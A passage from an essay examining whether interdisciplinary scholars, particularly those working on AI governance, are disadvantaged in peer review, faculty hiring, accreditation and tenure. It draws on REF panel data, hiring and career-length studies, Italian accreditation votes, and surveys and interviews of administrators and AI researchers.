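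Discussion also has benefits. In *Meetings that matter* (2025), Oxley reports that panellists who expect to defend their views to colleagues read proposals more systematically.

### The same article before different panels

The United Kingdom's Research Excellence Framework (REF) comes close to a natural experiment on how the choice of panel affects an article's score. Panels in 34 subject areas score published research from one star (nationally recognized) to four (world-leading), and the government uses the results to distribute research funding. Co-authors at different universities can submit the same article to different panels. In *Does the perceived quality of interdisciplinary research vary between fields?*, Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2023) found 8,015 such articles in the 2021 exercise. An article's quality is the same for every panel, so differences between its scores must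 come from the panels.

Different panels gave the same article the same score 58.9 percent of the time. Panels agreed more often on articles that were submitted many times, probably because those articles were unusually good. Thelwall and colleagues estimated that panels would agree on an ordinary article about 53 percent of the time. Two articles picked at random would have the same score 38.5 percent of the time.

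Whether 53 percent is low depends on how often two independent readings within one field agree. The REF data contain little evidence of this, because most panels noticed duplicates and gave them a single score. Thelwall and colleagues estimated 70 percent agreement using archaeology, whose panel apparently did not check for duplicates. That estimate rests on 44 articles, and they call their inferences tenuous.

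Some panels were also consistently stricter than others. The table shows the panels closest to AI governance and includes only cases where another panel scored the same article differently.

| Panel | Disagreements with other panels | Average difference in stars |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science and informatics | 230 | +0.17 |
| Law | 54 | +0.04 |
| Philosophy | 2 | 0.00 |
| Politics and international studies | 87 | −0.33 |

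If every disagreement was by a single star, the politics panel gave the lower score in about two-thirds of its disagreements, and the computer science panel gave the higher score in almost three-fifths. The politics panel may have applied a stricter standard, or the computer science panel may have liked collaborative work more. There are too few philosophy cases to draw a conclusion. The sample is also favourable, because researchers choose some of their best work for the exercise. Thelwall and colleagues cite a review of the 2014 round that found no evidence of a disadvantage for interdisciplinary research, but some evidence that universities had held such research back because they feared a disadvantage.

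### Bias, weaker work or uncertain reviewers

Bammer (2016), in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?*, gives two possible explanations for the Australian result. Reviewers may treat interdisciplinary proposals unfairly, or the proposals may be worse. Bromham and colleagues also leave both possibilities open. Interdisciplinary teams need time to build a shared language, and a team that is still building one may well submit a less focused plan.

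Weaker work can't be the whole explanation, though. If interdisciplinary research were generally worse, it should do badly everywhere, but it did no worse at COST and slightly better at multi-subject journals. Authors might send their best interdisciplinary papers to the journals that welcome them, however, and the data can't rule this out. The REF comparison avoids this problem because it compares different judges' scores for the same article. It shows that the choice of judges affects the score, but not that interdisciplinary articles score lower on average than disciplinary ones.

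The line between bias and quality is also less clear than it sounds, as Bammer's own research shows. A study of whether doctors should prescribe heroin to dependent users needed an estimate of how many users there were, an ethical analysis and a forecast for the illegal drug market. Only the economists' work was new by the standards of their discipline. The project also examined a police concern that prescriptions would draw users to the area, which was not a research question in any of the disciplines. A demographer could have correctly called the demography routine and still missed the project's value. Much AI governance research is similar. The technical part may be an ordinary audit of a model, and the contribution may be what the audit implies for a regulator.

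There is little evidence of outright hostility to outsiders. COST showed no rivalry between disciplines, and Lamont's panellists thought they were more lenient towards other fields than towards their own. *Applicants as reviewers*, a study of a scheme in which applicants score each other's proposals, found that reviewers from outside a proposal's discipline gave slightly higher scores than those inside it (p = 0.011), although the call was aimed at interdisciplinary projects. There is better support for the milder bias that Oxley describes, a preference for research like one's own. This bias would hurt a proposal that only partly resembles any panellist's work.

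Reviewer uncertainty is the third possible explanation, but it can raise an average proposal's chances when the funding cutoff is high. Suppose two proposals both deserve a score of 60 and the panel funds everything above 70. Suppose also that scores are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10 for the disciplinary proposal, which reviewers understand fairly well, and 14 for the interdisciplinary one, which they are less sure about. The panel would then fund the disciplinary proposal 16 percent of the time and the interdisciplinary one 24 percent of the time. The Australian programme had a high cutoff, funding fewer than one proposal in five, and interdisciplinary proposals still did worse.

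Uncertainty does hurt a proposal if a single doubtful reviewer can block it. Suppose three reviewers must all approve, and each has a 40 percent chance of doing so. If they share standards and always agree, the proposal passes 40 percent of the time. If they come from different fields and judge independently, it passes 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6 percent of the time. Few panels have a formal veto, but the fault-finding that Oxley observed has much the same effect.

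A mismatch between the work and its judges therefore explains more of the evidence than hostility or poor quality does. It accounts for the difference between single-subject and multi-subject journals, the COST findings and the REF disagreements. For the Australian proposals, some difference in quality is still possible.

### From papers and proposals to careers

Authors can choose a journal that suits the paper and try another after a rejection, but tenure candidates normally get one decision, from a department they joined years earlier. The result for single-subject journals is therefore a better guide to tenure than the average over all 62 journals. But a manuscript's topic is a poor measure of how interdisciplinary a career is. Someone who writes separate papers for computer scientists and for lawyers might have no trouble at any journal and still puzzle a committee that reads the papers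 together.

The panels that Lamont and colleagues studied had members from many disciplines who shared little background, so they had to explain their standards and defer to whoever knew the field. Colleagues in one department share more of their standards and have less need to explain them. If none of them knows the legal half of a candidate's work, there may be nobody to defer to. As a written safeguard for this situation, the REF requires an interdisciplinary article to meet the standards for originality and significance of at least one of its fields, but not necessarily all of them.

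The effect of uncertainty may also reverse at tenure, because the bar is lower relative to the candidates. Most candidates passed in Harvard's most recent figures. A candidate who deserves a 60 and needs a 55 will pass 69 percent of the time if scores have a standard deviation of 10, but only 64 percent of the time if it is 14. Erratic judgments therefore hurt people who would otherwise pass. Reviewers who respond to doubt by giving a safe, middling score would help these candidates, and so would the leniency towards unfamiliar fields that Lamont's panellists described. Nobody has measured which of these reactions is most common in tenure committees.

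Earlier journal and grant decisions have one definite effect on tenure review, because the committee counts publications and grants. If grant decisions are independent, a researcher who submits five single-field proposals at the Australian success rates has a 68 percent chance of winning at least one grant, compared with 55 percent for five proposals at the interdisciplinary end of the scale. In a department that expects a grant before tenure, that lower chance would put an interdisciplinary candidate at a disadvantage even if every committee member admired the research.

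## Hiring, career length and tenure rates

Career records show a penalty for interdisciplinary researchers in hiring and career length. The highest-ranked American universities tend to hire new professors whose doctoral research was less interdisciplinary, and the most interdisciplinary biomedical researchers stop publishing much earlier than most of their colleagues. Neither finding concerns tenure, for which the American evidence consists of a few reports from single universities. The best measurements on tenure come from a national accreditation scheme in Italy.

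### Who gets hired at top universities

Zheng, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines*, traced 32,977 people who earned doctorates between 2005 and 2018 and then took a first tenure-track post at one of 355 American universities. They measured each person's interdisciplinarity by the median Rao-Stirling index of the papers that person published around the time of the doctorate. They ranked universities separately in each of 24 subfields by how well their graduates do on the academic job market.

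In four of five broad fields, people with higher scores were less likely to start at a university in the top 5 percent. For each 0.1 increase in the score, the odds fell by 10.5 percent in the social sciences, 11.2 percent in physics and engineering, 12.4 percent in biology and health, and 13.1 percent in the life and earth sciences. These estimates adjust for the rank of the doctoral university, the graduate's papers, citations and collaborators, and the seniority and output of the supervisor.

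For a social scientist with a 10 percent chance of such a post (odds of 1 to 9), a rise of 0.1 would cut the odds by 10.5 percent but lower the chance by only about one percentage point, to 9 percent. A rise of 0.3, about the difference between the AI liability article and the machine learning paper with a few law references in the earlier examples, would lower the chance to about 7 percent. The penalty shrank as the researchers widened their definition of a top university from the best 5 percent to the best 20 percent.

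Top departments seem to prefer people who resemble them. Their existing professors do less interdisciplinary work than professors elsewhere. In the social sciences, the average interdisciplinarity score falls from 0.40 at the 90th percentile of universities to 0.35 at the very top. In their doctoral papers, new professors with low scores had also cited much the same mix of disciplines as their new colleagues, especially at higher-ranked universities. But the data cover hires and not applications, so some of the gap could arise because interdisciplinary graduates apply to these departments less often.

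Bias in hiring may also not show up in tenure rates. A department that dislikes interdisciplinary research can avoid hiring people who do it. The few it does hire will be those whose work it already likes, and they may get tenure as often as everyone else.

If top departments hold interdisciplinary applicants to a higher standard, those they hire should be unusually good, just as interdisciplinary papers accepted by a journal biased against them should be. The publication records fit this. In biology and health, a rise of 0.1 in the doctoral score was associated with 0.65 more papers in the fifth year after the doctorate at top-10-percent universities, and 0.33 more at other universities. Better laboratories and more students could explain part of that difference.

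### The exception for mathematics and computing

Zheng and colleagues found no comparable overall penalty in the fifth field, mathematics and computing. This suggests that citing other fields need not hurt the job prospects of people who write about AI governance during a computer science doctorate.

Among graduates of top universities, a higher score went with a lower chance of a top post in every field, even mathematics and computing. Graduates of the top 10 percent of universities made up 40 percent of new professors across all fields. Someone who finishes a doctorate at a leading computer science department and hopes to join another should probably expect some penalty for a higher score.

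It is also unclear which kinds of interdisciplinary research computer scientists accept. The study's category combines computer science with mathematics, and its graduates did the least interdisciplinary doctoral research of any field. A computing graduate can get a high interdisciplinarity score by citing biology, which a computer science department may accept much more readily than citing law. The newest doctorates in the sample date from 2018, so the study can't show how departments now treat applicants who work on AI policy.

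The 10.5 percent figure is the better guide for AI scholars trained in political science or another social science. The study has no figure for philosophers because it excluded the humanities for lack of good publication data.

### Scholars who change field

The penalty falls mostly on people who look for a job in the field of their doctorate. Among them, each 0.1 increase in the score lowered the probability of a post at a top-10-percent university by 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points. About 9 percent of the whole sample held such a post, so the loss is roughly between a thirtieth and a tenth of the average chance. For people hired into a different field, the score made little or no difference, though in the social sciences it slightly raised the chance of moving into a distant field at a top university.

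A computer science graduate with a dissertation on AI regulation might therefore do better to apply to a school of public policy than to a computer science department. How realistic this is depends on how many people trained in other fields the new field hires. In *Interdisciplinary Faculty Hiring*, Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore matched the doctoral and hiring departments of 107,039 American professors in 116 fields and found that 37 percent worked outside the field of their doctorate. The table shows the fields closest to AI governance, except law, which was not among the 116.

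| Hiring field | Professors with a doctorate from another field | Years from doctorate to first post, changed field | Years from doctorate to first post, same field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 81% | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| Information science | 70% | 6.2 | 4.2 |
| Computer science | 28% | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| Philosophy | 23% | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| Political science | 18% | 3.4 | 3.0 |

Public policy and information science departments often hire people trained in other fields, while philosophy and political science departments mostly hire people trained in their own. In every field in the table, people who changed field took longer to get a first tenure-track post. Across all fields, they waited 1.8 years longer, and more of them held temporary research posts in the meantime. Those years come before the tenure clock starts, though, and give doctoral papers more time to collect citations, which accumulate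 slowly.

Field changers also published 6.3 percent more papers in their first five years as professors than comparable colleagues. These years cover most of the probationary period, so a short publication list is unlikely to explain any trouble they have at tenure. This result, too, covers only people who found a post, and Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore cannot tell whether changing field made them productive or only productive people managed to change.

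Changing field is different from doing interdisciplinary research. About 78 percent of the field changers worked on the same topics before and after they were hired, and 43 percent had been publishing on their new field's topics all along. The latter group would include a computer scientist who joins a policy school after years of writing about regulation. The new colleagues may see work that computer scientists considered interdisciplinary as ordinary policy research, which would explain why the hiring penalty disappears for people who move.

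### Getting any faculty job

Lawrence (2024) studied who gets a faculty job in the first place in *A Multilevel Analysis to Examine Interdisciplinary Research Experience Among Doctoral Graduates*, a Virginia Tech dissertation based on a national survey of people who completed doctorates in 2021. The analysis covers 28,928 graduates of 186 institutions. Nearly 46 percent of the graduates had written an interdisciplinary dissertation.

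Of these, 17.0 percent had a faculty job lined up, compared with 17.7 percent of graduates with a single-discipline dissertation. After adjustments for sex, race, citizenship, field and institution, an interdisciplinary dissertation lowered the odds by an estimated 5 percent, which was not statistically significant. Lawrence's counts show that in mathematics and computer science, 15.6 percent of the interdisciplinary group and 17.3 percent of the others had a faculty job. The figures were 22.6 and 23.9 percent in psychology and the social sciences, and 41.9 and 41.7 percent in the humanities and arts. All three differences are small enough to be due to chance.

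Lawrence found that graduates of institutions where the share of interdisciplinary dissertations was 10 percentage points higher had about 10 percent lower odds of a faculty job. However, graduates who wrote interdisciplinary dissertations did about as well as others from the same institution, so the cause is more likely to be some difference between institutions than a penalty on individuals.

These results are compatible with those on top universities, because interdisciplinary graduates could be as likely as others to find a faculty job somewhere but less likely to find one at a leading department. The survey also covers graduates early in their careers, and many scientists become professors only years later, after temporary research posts. Lawrence also had to exclude 17,287 graduates who had no definite plans yet, about a third of respondents. If interdisciplinary graduates were more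 often still looking, which would fit the longer waits of people who change field, the study would not show it.

### Careers that end early

In *Slow convergence*, Berkes, Marion and colleagues (2024) followed 154,021 people who received biomedical doctorates between 1970 and 2013. They scored each paper by the share of its references outside its main discipline, and each person by the median score of their papers from around the time of the dissertation. They counted a career as over when someone had published nothing for five years.

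Half of the most interdisciplinary 1 percent of researchers, a group of only about 1,500 people, stopped publishing within about eight years. Among moderately interdisciplinary researchers, who make up 65 percent of the sample, it took more than 20 years for half to stop. Researchers just below the top 1 percent and those in the least interdisciplinary quarter also stopped earlier than this middle group.

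Weak papers don't seem to explain why interdisciplinary researchers leave early. Berkes and colleagues found that an article one standard deviation more interdisciplinary than average was about 2.4 percentage points less likely to be in the bottom quarter for citations, which meant 11 or fewer by 2018. Most of this advantage came from citing any outside work at all, since articles that cited only their own discipline did much worse than the rest. Researchers who had started out interdisciplinary gained slightly more from interdisciplinary papers than those who had started out disciplinary, so the people who left early included some of those best suited to interdisciplinary work.

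Berkes and colleagues suspect that tenure criteria contribute to the exits, noting that someone who has held a temporary research post could be approaching tenure review at about eight years. The timing is weak evidence for this. In Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore's more recent data, new professors waited an average of 6.8 years after the doctorate for a first tenure-track post in medicine and health, and 9.2 years in the natural sciences. If the people Berkes and colleagues studied waited anywhere near as long, many who stopped by year eight never came up for tenure.

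People stop publishing for many reasons other than losing a tenure case, and many of them never had one. A researcher may join a company that keeps its results private, or take a teaching-only post. The publication records also come from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, so a biologist who moved into computer science and published only in its conferences could appear to have left research. The most interdisciplinary researchers are probably the most likely to make such a move. The measure also misses some people who lost a tenure case, because a professor who is denied tenure but keeps publishing at another university counts as a survivor.

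Among researchers who kept publishing, those who began above the median in interdisciplinarity became markedly more disciplinary in the first few years after the doctorate, while those who began below it became more interdisciplinary. Berkes and colleagues checked that this was not simply due to the most interdisciplinary researchers leaving. Some may have narrowed their work to get or keep a job, although others may just have moved on from an unusually broad dissertation. If career pressure is the reason, a sixth-year tenure file does not show the full penalty, because the candidate has already given up the riskier research.

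### Tenure rates at two universities

The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Encouraging Interdisciplinarity* reports that, according to assistant vice chancellor Peyton Smith, institutional data suggested that professors involved in interdisciplinary activities got tenure at or slightly above the rate for the rest of the faculty. Several committees at the university had said that interdisciplinary professors have a harder time earning tenure. Smith gave no figures and did not define the activities, so the interdisciplinary group might include professors who joined an interdisciplinary research centre but whose own papers stay within one field.

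Even an accurate tenure rate can mislead if it leaves out the people who quit before the review. In this invented example, interdisciplinary professors leave early more often:

| | Disciplinary | Interdisciplinary |
|---|---|---|
| Hired | 100 | 100 |
| Left before the review | 10 | 30 |
| Reviewed | 90 | 70 |
| Received tenure | 72 | 60 |
| Tenure rate among those reviewed | 80% | 86% |
| Tenure rate among those hired | 72% | 60% |

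Interdisciplinary professors would appear to do worse if an administrator followed everyone from the day of hiring, unless most of the 30 had left for better jobs. They would appear to do slightly better if the administrator looked only at the reviews.

At the University of Texas at Austin, professors complained of the opposite pattern. Inside Higher Ed reported that only eight of 14 candidates (57 percent) in the College of Liberal Arts were recommended for tenure one year, down from about 81 percent the year before. According to professors familiar with the cases, five of the six unsuccessful candidates worked in interdisciplinary fields, and all six were from minority groups. Thirty-two faculty members wrote to the president and provost to object that the interdisciplinary centres, including those for ethnic studies, had no formal say in the process.

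The numbers are too small to show much. Eight of the 14 candidates succeeded, and nine would have succeeded at 64 percent, the college's lowest rate in the previous eight years.

A bigger problem is that race and kind of research overlapped almost completely among the candidates who failed. Separating the two would require information about the eight who succeeded, and the report doesn't describe them. If all eight were white and five did interdisciplinary work, then every white interdisciplinary scholar succeeded and every minority one failed, which would point to race. If all eight worked in traditional disciplines and five belonged to minorities, then most minority scholars in traditional disciplines succeeded while all the interdisciplinary scholars failed, which would point to the research. Both versions fit the published facts. Race and research could also have acted together, if reviewers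 were quicker to doubt unfamiliar research when a minority scholar had done it.

The same overlap exists in the national data, though it is weaker. In Lawrence's sample, 51.0 percent of American graduates from underrepresented minorities wrote interdisciplinary dissertations, compared with 45.5 percent of other American graduates. Zheng and colleagues found that women's doctoral research was more interdisciplinary than men's, with average scores of 0.45 and 0.41. Their hiring estimates adjust for gender but not for race, so part of the apparent penalty for interdisciplinary research could be a penalty for being a minority scholar.

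### Accreditation votes in Italy

A brief search found no study of American tenure votes that measures how interdisciplinary the candidates were. *Interdisciplinary Research, Tenure Review, and Guardians of the Disciplinary Order* (Mäkinen, Evans and McFarland, 2025) draws on interviews with members of departments at a private university. Those interviews can show how members reason about interdisciplinary candidates, but not how often they vote no.

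The nearest substitute is *A New Take on the Categorical Imperative* (Fini, Jourdan and colleagues, 2023), which analyses 55,497 applications from the first round of Italy's national accreditation, in 2012. Since a reform in 2010, academics in Italy have needed this accreditation in a discipline before a public university can appoint them as associate or full professors. A panel of five full professors judged the applications in each of 174 disciplines, and a candidate needed four votes. The panels approved 43 percent of the applications.

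The researchers measured a candidate's fit with the discipline by the share of the candidate's articles that had appeared in journals where the discipline's senior professors also published. They measured past performance by adding up the impact factors of the journals in which the candidate had published. A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations its recent articles receive.

Poorly matched candidates did worse at every level of performance. Among those with weak records, the predicted chance of approval was 21 percent for a poor match and 31 percent for a good one, making it about 32 percent lower for the poor match. Among those with strong records, the chances were 38 and 75 percent, or about 49 percent lower for the poor match.

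The penalty for interdisciplinary candidates grew as their records improved. Doubts about ability alone can't easily explain this, because a strong record ought to settle them. Fini and colleagues argue that panels were protecting their discipline. They reason that a successful outsider, unlike a mediocre one, is likely to attract money and followers and could change what the discipline studies and which methods it accepts. In support, they found that the penalty rose more steeply with performance in small disciplines, in disciplines with their own journals, and on panels whose members were typical of the discipline.

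Articles in distant journals may be excellent but irrelevant to the post, so Fini and colleagues repeated the analysis counting only each candidate's articles in the discipline's own journals. The pattern remained, but the estimate was smaller. They also checked whether the panels merely found the candidates hard to judge. Panels whose members had published in a wider range of fields penalized strong outsiders less, but still penalized them.

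Grant reviewers, by contrast, showed little hostility to outsiders. This may be because a funding panel awards money for a few years, whereas the Italian panels decided who could become a senior member of their own discipline. Fini and colleagues expect protective behaviour only in the second situation. Tenure review closely resembles that situation, since the department is choosing a colleague who may stay for thirty years and vote on every later hire. If they are right, an AI governance scholar can't rely on an outstanding record to make up for a poor fit, and the record might even alarm some colleagues.

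The comparison with tenure is inexact in other ways. Poor match is only a rough sign of interdisciplinary research, because a conventional astrophysicist who applied in theoretical physics would also score low. The panels didn't work alongside the candidates, whereas a department does so for five or six years before it votes. Approval brought only the right to apply for posts, so a panel had less reason to worry that a rejection would end someone's career. Italian candidates could also apply in several disciplines at once, while an American assistant professor with one tenure home normally has to convince that department.

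## What department chairs, committees and AI researchers say

Career records show who got a post or an accreditation, but not the reasoning of the people who voted. Researchers have asked department members, university administrators and AI scholars about that reasoning. Respondents repeatedly describe junior scholars postponing, trimming or disguising interdisciplinary research before any tenure committee sees it. These accounts help explain how a penalty could arise, but measuring its size would take figures like those Zheng and colleagues have for hiring.

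### Waiting until after tenure

Mäkinen and colleagues interviewed 59 people at a prestigious private university to learn how tenure norms that favour disciplinary research survive in departments even though universities have promoted interdisciplinary research for decades. Some interviewees were department chairs or directors of interdisciplinary centres. The others were untenured professors, both disciplinary and interdisciplinary, in the sciences, engineering, the social sciences and the humanities.

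Mäkinen and colleagues conclude that department members themselves maintain the norms against doing interdisciplinary research before tenure. Members do this partly through small routines of evaluation and gatekeeping, and partly by giving reasons that make the exclusion of this research seem legitimate. The researchers call this exclusion "expulsion". Some scholars defend these norms, and others argue that tenure standards should expand.

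A norm like this could end interdisciplinary research in a department even if nobody votes against tenure, because junior professors may postpone such research or leave. The interviews come from only one university, and departments elsewhere may be less strict.

A chair can value interdisciplinary research and still tell someone to wait. In University Affairs' *Interdisciplinary scholarship needs to be normalized within professions*, the digital historian Ian Milligan describes the problem at his own Canadian university, Waterloo, where the history department and the school of accounting belong to the same faculty. Few people on a faculty-wide committee know the tenure standard for both an accountant and a poet, so the committee sensibly defers to outside experts in the candidate's field. Chairs and deans then lose much of their influence, and a candidate who did what the university encouraged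 can still fail to impress those experts. Mentors who know this give cautious advice that favors disciplinary work.

On this account, the advice is a prediction of how outside experts will judge the work. An interviewer would struggle to tell an honest prediction from an excuse, since a chair who personally thinks little of a colleague's policy papers can also blame those experts.

Whether waiting for tenure is good advice depends partly on what professors do once they have it. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024), which combines seven large data sources, gives the advice some support. More than half of faculty add a new research agenda after tenure, and their work tends to become more novel. But it also has less impact, with a smaller share of hits, and publication rates tend to fall outside the laboratory sciences. Nearly everyone continues at least one line of research from before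 tenure. Novel research isn't necessarily interdisciplinary, and the data exclude everyone who failed to get tenure, so they can't show whether waiting was wise.

A scholar probably loses more by waiting in AI governance than in most fields. An assistant professor who started in 2020 and followed the advice to wait would have begun publishing on AI governance in about 2026, after the release of ChatGPT and the negotiation of the European Union's AI Act.

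According to the National Academies, some junior professors may avoid the choice by doing interdisciplinary work in a disciplinary way, for example by publishing the mathematical part of a project in a mathematics journal that their own field doesn't read. Others add purely disciplinary research unrelated to their main interest. Victoria Interrante, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota, told the committee's convocation that interdisciplinary research is risky for tenure and compared the start of a project to two years of picking rocks out of a field before planting anything. Interrante advised keeping enough safe projects going to be able to take on uncertain ones.

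The problem extends beyond research to teaching and advising. Interdisciplinary professors often teach with colleagues elsewhere, give courses in other departments and advise students there. The National Academies found that the home department may give them little or no credit for this work. Some universities don't allow them to advise graduate students in another department, even when they would be the best choice. An AI governance scholar in a computer science department might therefore be unable to supervise a law student who needs their help.

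### Surveys of administrators and researchers

The National Academies also ran surveys for the 2005 report. One went to provosts, and 57 institutions responded. Another, on the committee's website, was answered by 423 people. Respondents could rank the top five obstacles to interdisciplinary research at their institution from a list that included budget control, space, publication, credit for joint authorship, and promotion and tenure criteria. In both surveys, more respondents ranked promotion criteria first than any other obstacle.

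Administrators named their own institutions' promotion criteria as the main problem, which is unusual. They were also more pessimistic than the researchers. According to the National Academies, 90 percent of respondents to the provost survey saw major impediments at their institution, compared with 71 percent of respondents to the researcher survey.

The ranking is weaker evidence than it appears, though, because an obstacle can rank first and still be small. The same people rated their institutions as fairly supportive of interdisciplinary research, at about 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10 in both surveys. The question was also about obstacles to the research, not tenure decisions. Strict promotion criteria could discourage people from doing interdisciplinary research without causing anyone who does it to be denied tenure.

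The committee warned that the respondents were not a random sample. About 97 percent of those in the web survey did at least some interdisciplinary research, and only a quarter held junior posts, so most had already got through the process they were criticizing. The provost survey also included participants from outside universities, such as the Jackson Laboratory and the National Dairy Council.

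Both groups put publication and authorship credit near the bottom of the list. This agrees with the very small penalty that Xiang and colleagues later found at physical-science journals. But in Roy and colleagues' survey of environmental researchers, *Survey highlights barriers to interdisciplinary environmental science* (2013), most respondents reported difficulty publishing work that didn't fit disciplinary boundaries. They agreed with the earlier respondents about careers. Asked about institutional support, they most often mentioned limits to advancement and lack of credit for promotion and tenure. A majority also reported tensions with their departments and institutions. Fewer reported tensions with their collaborators over methods and theories, which suggests that the organization of the university caused them more trouble than the research did.

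Pfirman, Collins and colleagues (2005), in *To Thrive and Prosper*, surveyed heads of environmental programmes through a council of environmental deans and directors. Of the 19 institutions that answered a question about written procedures for hiring and promoting interdisciplinary professors, three had them and four were writing them. The other 12 presumably decided case by case.

Pfirman and colleagues draw on the survey, other universities' documents and their own experience to describe how standards change between hiring and tenure. A university recruits someone for interdisciplinary research, then increasingly judges that person on individual contributions. Committee members ask what the candidate personally did in a paper with many authors, and why the candidate isn't at the top of the list of comparable scholars. Both questions are reasonable for a disciplinary candidate, but someone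 who works in teams across several fields may have no obvious peers, and the people who draw up the list are more familiar with the disciplinary stars on it.

Interdisciplinary professors often join small units that are still taking shape, and they get drawn into building them. Pfirman and colleagues say one of the saddest outcomes is when a scholar creates a successful programme and is then denied tenure. Universities setting up AI policy centres could easily put an assistant professor in this position.

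Smaller inquiries at single institutions produced similar findings. ITHS, an institute for translational health science, collected answers from 118 professors in six health science schools and a college of engineering for its *APT Survey Summary Report*. The respondents valued interdisciplinary collaboration and many already practised it, but they reported that promotion committees often didn't know what counts as interdisciplinary research or how to evaluate it. The response rate is unknown because the schools sent the survey through mailing lists. An editorial in MIT's faculty newsletter reports that about 15 untenured professors took their worries about interdisciplinary work to the provost, Rafael Reif. It mentions numerous interdisciplinary colleagues who had failed to get tenure, but says it doesn't question those outcomes.

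None of these surveys has a comparison group. Assistant professors in single-discipline posts also complain that tenure committees overlook their teaching, undervalue their collaborations and keep the standards vague. Finding out whether interdisciplinary scholars have more to complain about would require asking both groups the same questions. The surveys do establish that worry about how tenure review treats interdisciplinary scholars is common among administrators as well as researchers. *Promoting the Interdisciplinary Faculty Member*, from the Georgetown University provost's blog, treats the fair evaluation of work that combines fields as a common problem for universities.

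### What AI researchers hide, trim or drop

Two interview studies of AI researchers describe the pressure in more detail, though both cover research incentives in general, not just tenure.

Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research*, interviewed 26 people, most of them at universities, between March and August 2025. The interviewees build AI systems with hospitals, charities and public agencies for groups such as homeless people, farmers who can barely read, and expectant mothers in rural areas. A project succeeds only if the partner can use the system, which can take years of field work and engineering.

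One participant recalled that early on, the only way to publish such work was to "smuggle it in" to a conventional AI venue by writing a paper about a new method and presenting the field work as an application of it. Reviewers gave the application little weight, so the participant spent a lot of effort on methodological improvements that weren't useful. One of the paper's authors had similarly added trivial hardness theorems (proofs that a problem is difficult for a computer to solve efficiently) to satisfy traditionally minded reviewers.

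Presenting field research as theory in this way could hurt a candidate twice at tenure. A computer scientist who reads the paper for the committee may correctly conclude that the theorem is trivial and never learn that the two pages on the application took three years. A good field researcher would then look like a mediocre theorist.

Majumdar and colleagues report that researchers set valuable work aside because their institutions don't recognize the time that engineering and deployment take. One participant explained that a doctoral student on such a project may spend months on engineering with no clear route to a paper, while other students publish three papers a year. Another blamed a culture in academic computer science that rewards publishing many papers. A third, however, doubted that the partner organization would have used their methods at all if novelty had been the only aim.

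The complaint about having nowhere to publish is already out of date. It concerns the start of one person's career, and Majumdar and colleagues recruited participants through seven conferences, tracks and workshops that now publish such work. The complaint about publication counts still applies, because new venues don't shorten the field work.

Fahimi, Russo and colleagues (2024), in *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning*, interviewed ten senior computer scientists in Europe during 2022 about their research on fair AI. Several wanted to involve the people their systems affect, but they usually cut back the social part of a project first, postponing or omitting user studies when time ran short. One researcher who had planned to test how users perceived an algorithm asked colleagues to stand in for the users. A professor sent doctoral students to do "short ethnographic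 studies" at partner organizations. The students had no formal training and spent several days there, although ethnographers normally spend a long time with the people they study.

Seven of the ten interviewees were full professors, so most were not protecting themselves against a tenure committee. They described projects that last three to five years, staff whose salaries depend on the next grant, and more new papers than anyone can read. Fairness research also had to suit the people already in the laboratory. One professor described sitting down with whoever was employed there and working out what they could do.

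This counts against the advice to wait until after tenure. If full professors who want to do more social research still cut it back, job security alone won't free younger scholars to do the work they have postponed. By then they will be running laboratories staffed by people trained for something else. However, the sample was only ten people, most of whom had collaborated on one EU-funded project, and a philosopher or lawyer who works alone and has no staff to pay may find it much easier to change direction. Not everyone regretted the narrow focus, either. One early contributor to the field thought computer scientists should stick to computational and statistical questions and leave the "political ones" to others.

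### Fringe topics that became popular

Departments can also change their minds about a topic. Two of the European researchers had worked on fairness when most computer scientists cared about speed and scale. One of them remembered a "relatively tough period" of convincing colleagues that fairness mattered, but said the early mismatch with computer science "does not hurt anymore". An early paper by another participant had more than 4,000 citations by the time Fahimi and colleagues wrote up the interviews.

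Computer scientists accepted fairness research largely when it dealt with biased datasets, accuracy measures and fairness metrics, which they already knew how to compare. Their acceptance of the topic therefore did little for scholars who contributed user studies or legal analyses. Fahimi and colleagues interviewed ten people who had stayed in fairness research. They found participants through a project directory, which would not have included someone who worked on fairness in 2012 and gave up, or lost a job over it.

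AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act according to human values, seems to have followed a similar course. *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes two academics on the change. It appeared in Transformer, a publication about AI that gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety research. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalled that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. She now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, with no shortage of students.

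Popularity with students should help a candidate, since a department needs people to teach and supervise them, but it is less clear whether it changes how senior colleagues vote. An assistant professor hired in 2016 would normally have come up for tenure in about 2022, before much of this change, and the professors who thought alignment was fringe then are mostly still in their departments. The enthusiasm Krueger and Saphra describe is also for technical research. A department may be glad to tenure someone who studies the internals of neural networks but not know how to evaluate someone who writes about licensing rules for AI developers.

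Safety researchers' publishing habits may also hurt them at tenure review. Many of them post results on preprint servers or on LessWrong, an online forum, because peer review is slow compared with the pace of AI. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which in AI is like three years elsewhere. In a 2023 post, Krueger listed the reasons that researchers outside universities give for avoiding academic venues, including that they already work with everyone they want to talk to. Assistant professors still need refereed papers, because a tenure committee that counts them will probably give little weight to a forum post, even if it is widely read and shapes the field.

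Neither Krueger nor Saphra describes a tenure case, and both are technical researchers. First-hand accounts by professors of AI law, AI governance and AI ethics would be more useful here, because a computer science department is less able to judge their work. The two interview studies don't fill this gap. Fahimi and colleagues interviewed only computer scientists, not the social scientists who work with them. Majumdar and colleagues sought experienced researchers with successful collaborations and found their addresses in university and company directories, which tends to exclude anyone who left research after a failed tenure case. Neither study set out to interview law or public policy faculty, or the committee members who vote on AI scholars.

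### In defence of disciplinary judgment

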